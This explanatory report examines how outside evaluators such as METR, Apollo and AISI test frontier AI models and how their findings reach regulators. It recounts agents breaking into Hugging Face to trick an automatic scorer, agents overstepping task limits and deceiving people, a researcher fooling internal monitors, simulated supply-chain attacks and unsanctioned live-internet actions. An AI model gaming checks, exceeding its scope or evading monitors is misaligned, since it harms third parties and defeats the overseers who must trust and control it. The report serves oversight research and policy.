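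Anthropic has a partial answer, because replacing one entry-level researcher is a long way from automating all of R&D, which would not in itself be a catastrophe. A one-in-three chance of replacing the researcher would still mean a much smaller chance of catastrophe. But the survey gives no figure for how much smaller, and the respondents may not have been good judges. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted their guesses at the upper limits of a model they had hardly used.

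The wording may also have tilted the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a higher safety level in Anthropic's policy, and its opening sentence described staff's answers as one of the company's main inputs on whether to rule that level out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. For later surveys, METR recommended more neutral wording, more respondents, a description of how much access each person had to the model, and either an option such as "<1%" or a blank where respondents could enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking things that might change before staff opinion does, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its spending on AI research.

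### A conclusion that METR accepted on other evidence

METR also raised two objections unrelated to the survey. The first was that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research is a good early proxy for other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but didn't look into it deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The second was that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still be fast enough to cause the harms Anthropic described. Anthropic's comparison was reassuring because an L4 is far from full automation, so this objection weakens its argument considerably.

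The ratings that METR gave to four of Anthropic's claims show where it thought the argument failed.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | – | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
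| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | – | Agrees |

METR accepted the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the third, but it was not sure that the conclusion followed from the premise. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and partly because there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

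Some of that outside evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made the claim. Months of public use without an alarming report can reassure someone in May, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model in February. The review therefore gives a regulator less reassurance that the developer had good grounds for its claim at the time than that the model turned out to be safe.

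METR calls a problem "critical" only if it is likely to change a report's key conclusion. It found no critical problems here because it already believed the conclusion based on outside evidence, so the absence of a critical rating doesn't mean that Anthropic's own case was sound. Without that evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and would have called some of the issues critical if the replies were inadequate.

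### The original review and the updated one

METR began the review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small team a confidential supplement with the survey questions and other evidence. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions. The original assessed the risk report as it then stood, and the updated version assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

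The versions reach the same conclusion but differ on two issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the original, METR calls the missing survey answer a significant issue. The survey also asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, and Anthropic's report left out that word, which METR calls a minor issue because it slightly overstated the result. METR removed both issues from the main findings of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix them, and explained the change in an appendix. The updated version therefore states near the top that METR had no issues with the presentation of the evidence, but METR recommends the original.

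Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR described the veto as a feature of the pilot stage and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

This was METR's second paired review of the year. In March, METR had published two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. One version covered the text of 11 February and the other covered a revision of 3 March. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Publishing two versions lets a developer correct mistakes while keeping a public record that they existed. Earlier, readers could learn only how many problems METR had raised.

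### What the 2025 pilot changed

The earlier case was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Its three general reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

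METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. A model might need to write out its thoughts to plan a complicated deception, but it could act on a simple bad motive, or notice that it was being tested, without writing anything. METR still thought this unlikely to cause serious harm with a model as limited as Opus 4. Unlike in 2026, it judged that the report contained enough evidence to support the conclusion.

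The most useful part of the pilot may have been METR's questions about training. METR gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. METR, which hadn't seen the training data, asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

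To check whether staff would confirm the company's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the completed checklist, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview could have exposed a flagrant falsehood, but it can't show that people across the company would have agreed. METR also couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models. It later acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that its methods wouldn't have withstood a developer determined to game the review.

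METR counted 17 minor and six significant issues in the first draft it reviewed. Its final review listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of which were new. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points in the published text, so people who read only the final documents can't see part of the review's effect.

Anthropic also let METR compare the redacted and unredacted reports and comment publicly on the redactions, which METR found reasonable. In the 2026 review of automated research, METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep its supporting evidence private, even though the argument relied heavily on that evidence.

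### What a review of an argument can miss

A reviewer can find a bad inference in a risk report more easily than a missing fact. The February report also covered chemical and biological weapons, in sections that METR didn't review. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from its models in this area from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For 11 months, the filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons hadn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and had generated around 133 million exchanges.

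Anthropic used another model to search the affected conversations, had staff read those that looked most dangerous, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it admitted that the February report hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. An outside reviewer could have checked every inference in the biology section without learning about the gap, because the section didn't mention the platforms. To find it, someone would probably have had to ask where the filters ran and then check the company's systems.

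For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything. The model took 24 minutes and found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. The model had much wider access than METR had for its review of the February report, but it was the developer's own product, as it pointed out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now order an outside review of these reports, but had not done so by the time of the August report.

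### A risk assessment of four companies

When METR reviews a risk report, it is also limited to the argument the developer chose to make. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR made its own argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, the pace of progress, and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR was assessing the companies' internal use of AI, so it could repeat the exercise whether or not a company was planning to release a model.

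After the private reports, the companies could keep their own secrets out of the public report, but they had no right to approve it as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But any company could have left without public notice before it approved the disclosures. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced its choice to allow this, among other choices.

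METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

To judge the means, METR looked at what agents could do. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and information from the companies about their internal use of agents. Where a program could easily check progress, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth, and anticipating what an adversary would do. These weaknesses matter for the conclusion because a deployment would need those skills to survive a search.

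To assess motive, METR gave little weight to tests of agents' tendencies and staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It relied more on real incidents, drawn from public documents, private company reports, and cheating in its own evaluations. It compared these incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. There is therefore good evidence that agents break rules to complete tasks, but much less that they want to escape human control.

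A model's opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' safeguards. The strongest models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. The companies also stated that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they could read a model's reasoning, they would have detected the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that this kind of evasion would be very hard for current models.

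METR judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also judged that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It called a small deployment plausible but did not estimate its probability. The limit on what agents could hide or keep running is more informative, because a regulator could compare it with the next assessment.

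In an update for supporters, METR called its own report the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. The report avoided one weakness of METR's earlier reviews, which had each assessed one company's answer to a question the company had chosen. This time METR chose the threat itself and could compare evidence from four companies. It still had to trust much of what the companies told it about their monitoring and training.

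### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The Decoder reported that METR then called on developers to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation. At the end of the month, OpenAI agreed to an investigation. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment.

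METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, including what the agents' instructions were, how they reasoned, and whether they had concealed what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. It also excluded related behaviour before and after the period OpenAI had chosen. The researchers could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not say whether OpenAI had responded well.

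The work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, because the first data were incomplete. OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this set, it provided 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. The researchers also received a record of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

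They could check whether the transcripts were complete only because they also had the messages. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI supplied both records, but a company that wanted to hide an agent would have had to remove it from each.

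METR found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's initial report, as summarised by The Decoder, had instead said that they broke in to steal the test's solutions. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some had other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining shared credentials, and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

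The difference matters for preventing another incident, because locking up the answers would deter an agent trying to steal them but do little about agents that already have them and are looking for a way to make their cheating pass. The finding also fits the Frontier Risk Report's description of agents that overstep their limits to complete a task.

Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They reported that it made errors they didn't notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and in one case didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The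 investigators caught no deliberate lies by the model, but they weren't confident that they would have detected them. METR concluded that it understood this incident less well than simpler ones that people could investigate by hand. The conclusion that agents rarely set out to deceive people is therefore less certain than the account of what they did, because an analyst sympathetic to the agents would be most likely to misjudge their intentions.

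OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. The private report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. In October, Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings but acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement calls. The published report marks many of the places where OpenAI withheld something, but readers cannot tell where the emphasis changed.

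## How do findings reach regulators, and what is lost on the way?

Officials rarely read an evaluator's raw results. Someone has usually selected, shortened or edited them first, as OpenAI and the investigators did with the report on the Hugging Face break-in. How much of the results reaches officials depends on who writes the version they read and who can change it. Findings reach regulators by five main routes.

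| Route | Who writes | Who can change the text | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in a system card | The developer, using the evaluator's results | The developer | The public, press and officials |
| Evaluator's own report | The evaluator | The evaluator, and the developer if the contract allows it | Mostly specialists |
| Confidential briefing | The speaker | The speaker | The officials in the room |
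| Testimony to legislators | The witness | The witness, within any duty of confidentiality | Legislators and the public |
| Testing by a government institute | The institute | The institute | Ministers, officials and the developer; the public if the institute publishes |

Some laws also oblige developers to send reports to a regulator themselves, whether or not an outsider has checked anything.

### From the system card to the Senate

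The developer decides how much of an external evaluator's work goes into its system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes two paragraphs to Apollo Research's work. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

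OpenAI printed that caveat next to the numbers. An official who copied only the two rates into a memo would make the result look like great progress, though Apollo considers it weak evidence. The seven-point summary at the front of the card, which is as far as many readers will get, mentions neither Apollo nor AISI.

OpenAI also revised the card on 9 September, six days after the release, expanding its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and explaining that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Anyone who briefed a minister on launch day had only the earlier, less cautious version.

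An evaluator that publishes its own report, with the developer's approval where its contract requires it, can keep details that a summary would remove. METR, for example, could publish all three of its conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cybersecurity lab Irregular, reports that success on the "Easy" challenges in one of the lab's suites rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. These challenges use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the label "Easy" may mislead an official about their difficulty. The evaluator has to explain such details to officials, because most people who read its full report are specialists.

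Officials can ask questions in a confidential briefing, and speakers can be franker. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described one planned for 16 September 2026, at which the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were to address senators of both parties for an hour. But a private briefing leaves no public text, so a developer or another evaluator can't correct a mistake, and nobody outside the room can tell whether a speaker mentioned the conditions of a test.

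Testimony leaves a public record. In September 2026, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate about scheming. He argued that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. Developers don't edit testimony, although a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement presumably still has to keep to it. Senators hear findings and recommendations together from the same person, and have to work out for themselves which recommendations follow from the measurements.

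### What government institutes add

A government institute's job is to inform the government, so it doesn't need to attract officials' attention. It can also employ people with security clearance, which matters most for risk modelling. The AI Security Institute says this work often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them. A private evaluator may be able to measure how much information a model can provide about a pathogen, but may not know which groups are trying to obtain that pathogen.

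In 2024, AISI described a form of preregistration in which staff write and approve the experiments and a draft report before they see the model. The draft includes the kind of headline statements they expect to make. This leaves less room to change the emphasis once the results are in, and it saves time. AISI estimated that even its lightest tier of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while the most demanding tier can take several weeks.

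The institutes mostly lack the power to make developers cooperate. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. These relationships can give it considerable access. By July 2026 AISI was testing AI companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them, which an outsider can do only with a company's permission, and the company can withdraw that permission.

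CAISI's position is similar, though it also has work within the US government. According to Apollo Research (2025), the US AI Action Plan asks CAISI and several defence and intelligence bodies to refine the Department of War's AI frameworks and issue a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. This gives CAISI influence over the AI that the government uses, but not the power to demand an unreleased model from a private company.

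AISI and CAISI don't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. AISI estimated in 2026 that two recent open models performed similarly on cyber tasks to closed models released four to seven months earlier. The models the institutes can test most freely are therefore somewhat behind the most capable ones. To test the newest closed models, the institutes depend on the developer's consent, much as METR does.

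Information can also get lost on its way back to the developer. AISI reports its results to companies before release so they can fix problems, but it doesn't want to reveal its full methods because a developer that knew the tests could prepare a model for them. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security.

### One result and its conditions

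AISI's test of Astra shows how much the meaning of a number depends on the test conditions. The institute tested whether Astra would stay within the bounds of difficult cybersecurity challenges, using simulations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra instead carried out supply-chain attacks on unrelated projects, tampering with software that other people rely on.

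On 28 September 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI had tested a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to prevent misuse. Someone repeating the figures could easily leave out either condition.

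| Condition dropped | What the reader would then believe | Why that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test was a simulation | Astra attacked real software projects | Other AI models played the part of the network, and no real system was reachable |
| The classifiers were off | The product on sale lets this happen 29.2% of the time | The figure describes the model without one of its protections |
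| The model was a pre-release version | The released model has exactly this rate | Later changes could have raised or lowered it |

The news headline writers were fairly careful to keep the first condition. The Next Web's headline kept "simulated", and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* kept "in testing".

Readers who know the test was simulated also need to know how much that weakens the result. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. AISI acknowledged that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes a target is simulated, the test is notably weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking real actions outside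 their scope.

AISI had encountered this problem earlier in 2026, when agents in one of its own cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had run the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wasn't involved, so the incident doesn't confirm the simulated result, but it makes it hard to dismiss such behaviour as limited to simulations.

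In that incident, as OpenAI described it, the agents knew which networks they could attack but had no explicit rule about how to use the internet. AISI considered this a possible contributing cause. AISI's simulations gave stronger evidence that such a rule matters. In results OpenAI published on 3 September, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%, 95% interval about 9% to 15%) when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in two of 500 (0.4%, upper limit about 1.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

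An official who sees only the first number might want to delay the release, while one who sees only the second might just tell users to write clearer instructions. Officials need both numbers because many users will forget to state the rule. It would also be wrong to treat 12% and 29.2% as measurements of the same quantity. The reports appeared 25 days apart, and a change in the scenarios, the model version or the definition of an attack could explain the difference.

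The comparison with Sol was also missing at first, because OpenAI's card gave no rate for Sol on this test. The card did compare the two models on another of AISI's measures, the length of maths problem they could solve without writing out their reasoning (30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol). AISI was still running follow-up experiments on the supply-chain test and may not have had a comparison ready. Meanwhile, both the card's summary and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* said that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

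OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in a particular situation. OpenAI relied partly on a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which, as Socket reported, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. AISI tested a single kind of situation, with a hard task and a tempting way out. But an official who read only OpenAI's summary on launch day would have learned that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol, and nothing about the simulated attacks.

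Retellings can also leave out favorable results. In the same round of testing, AISI ran an unprompted sabotage evaluation and found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

### Reporting standards tested on real reports

Several groups have tried to prevent these losses by listing what a report must contain. One of the most detailed lists is STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards and similar documents. A report that follows it should state, for example, how many questions a test contained, which safeguards were on, how humans scored on the test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

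*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people usually scored each evaluation independently, then all three authors settled disagreements and asked the companies for objections. McCaslin was also the first author of STREAM, so the paper tested the reports more than the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each at least partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to that total for any one evaluation. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one evaluation, and Google's met at most 5 of 19. No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what would prove the conclusion wrong.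 The chosen reports were unusually detailed, so ordinary practice was probably worse.

Some of the omissions would have misled an official. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format where the model has to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real gain. (SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.)

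Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test than the model had taken, which favors the model. Even so, a regulator can learn more from a rough comparison with experts than from a comparison with earlier models.

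STREAM would have been less help with Astra, because its first version covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or studies of people using AI. Audit cards cover more kinds of evaluation and more of the circumstances around them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a report should describe who the evaluators were, how they were chosen and paid, what access and resources they had, what they tested and how, and who reviewed the work. The report should also give its justifications, assumptions and limitations.

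They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from zero for no information to two for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and much worse on access (0.35). Integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid, had the lowest average, at 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero on it, and all three came from developers. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and AISI, which ask developers to be open, scored zero. The scores measure only disclosure, so a team that said it had no review and explained why would get full marks.

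In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for somebody to fill in such checklists. Their system collects published information automatically and displays it in one view for researchers and another for policy readers. They ran it on about 102,000 results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so an official will rarely find a second party's score to check against the first. Where several organisations had reported a score on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

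In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators to state at least the purpose of a test, its method, the exact system they tested, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. ISED also explains why a score needs a confidence interval. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so it may be no worse than a model that gets 87. For American guidance, ISED refers readers to NIST 800-2, a document on evaluation practice from the US standards agency, and to a report template from CAISI.

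ISED recommends that evaluators give the public less detail, trusted bodies such as governments more, and the developer the full findings, including weaknesses. A public account of how somebody broke a model's safeguards could help others do the same, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. This approach is sensible, but it means that the public and a regulator may properly read different versions of the same result. The public version should state that a fuller one exists, or readers will assume that evidence is lacking when the details were only left out.

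In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI, whose models evaluators test, recommends that a report state whether it measures the most a model can do, the strength of its safeguards, or the difference between models. The report should also state how much computing power the test used. When AISI raised the budget on one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so any single score was a lower bound. OpenAI also recommends that evaluators explain how they dealt with cheating, which had roughly doubled METR's first time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4.

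OpenAI published this guidance three months before the Astra card, which only partly follows it. The passage on AISI's test explains the purpose, method and limitations well, and it gives raw counts, so a reader can calculate an interval. But it doesn't identify the version AISI tested, the reasoning setting or the state of the safeguards, all of which OpenAI had asked others to report. It also omits AISI's relationship with OpenAI, which the Canadian guidance recommends describing.

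Access to the chain of thought was also uneven. Apollo couldn't read the reasoning of Sol, the more recent model, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's. In a footnote to its guidance, OpenAI says the advice doesn't cover tests of misalignment and tendencies, and calls for more work on them. AISI's supply-chain test was one of these, so the guidance offers little help with the Astra result that most needed careful reporting.

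Omissions like these would have consequences under a rule proposed earlier in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Developers would have to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the result. The list would include the assumptions that a model which fails a test task can't do the dangerous task it stands for, and that the testers drew out everything the model could do. A developer of high-risk systems that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified when the worry is a model acting by itself, so a strict version of the rule could stop development entirely. A regulator could require the list without the penalty. For Astra, the list would have put the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a simulation next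 to the number that depends on it.

### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, and his co-authors proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit can support. It could help a reader with little time judge how far to trust a conclusion before studying the method. The scale's AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They are separate from Charnock and colleagues' similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what a developer gives an evaluator.

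Most work in this field so far would rank low on such a scale. Apollo's three-day evaluation of Astra had a narrow purpose, and METR has acknowledged that its 2025 review of Anthropic would not have withstood a developer determined to game it. A label showing the level would help officials who would otherwise see the name METR or AISI and assume a full audit. But officials could start to treat "AAL-1" as a pass mark. The level would indicate only how thoroughly evaluators had examined Astra, so a minister would still need the finding and its conditions.

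### Between science and politics

Political scientists have studied similar problems in other fields. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), David Guston, who works on science policy, described boundary organisations, which sit between scientists and politicians. They produce things that both sides can use, such as a report or an agreed measure. People from both sides take part, along with staff who mediate between them. The organisation answers separately to each side, so scientists can object if it distorts the evidence and politicians can object if its work is of no use to them.

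AISI fits this description fairly well. It has a duty to inform ministers, and it publishes methods and open-source tools that other researchers can criticise. Researchers can use its Astra results, 29.2% and 6.3%, to compare two models under fixed conditions, while officials can use them as a reason to ask OpenAI what it has changed. Guston's idea suggests that the institute's most valuable staff may be those who can talk to both groups and notice when an official is using the figures for something they can't support.

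METR and Apollo brief governments and testify, but no legislature can hold them accountable for the quality of their advice as a minister can with AISI. They answer to their boards, to other researchers and, through their contracts, to the developers.

Developers are also the main reason Guston's idea doesn't fit neatly here. His account has two sides, science and government, but in this case developers own the systems being studied, decide who may examine them and often edit or write the reports that politicians read. A body could be properly accountable to both science and government and still have little to tell either if a developer refused it access.

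## What do laws and official agreements ask of outside evaluators?

Few of the laws passed by late 2026 take the decision about access away from the developer. Most only require a developer to describe whatever outside testing it has arranged. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first American state to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Those audits begin in 2028 and check a company's procedures, so NPR could still report that autumn that no law made third-party evaluation mandatory.

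### Europe's power to order a test

The European Commission has the strongest power over access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. It can ask for access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

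The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to evaluate any particular model, so this power is for doubtful cases rather than routine checks. The appointed experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one whose model they examine. That seems to exclude Faculty, which Anthropic pays, and a strict reading could also exclude nonprofits that work closely with developers.

The EU's Code of Practice covers routine cases. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody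 qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Either way, it has to justify the omission in its report to the AI Office.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues match the three possible standards it mentions to their own access levels: "best practice" to AL1 (prompts and outputs), "the state of the art" to AL2 (a limited view of the internals, such as word probabilities) and "more innovative" processes to AL3 (full access to the internals). The Commission hasn't adopted this reading. If it did, a company could meet the lowest standard without showing evaluators any of the model's internals, though it would still have to allow them at least 20 business days.

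### State laws in America

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's approach to using third parties, and the report that accompanies a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar.

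The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires a published framework, but adds an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement. A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is following its framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

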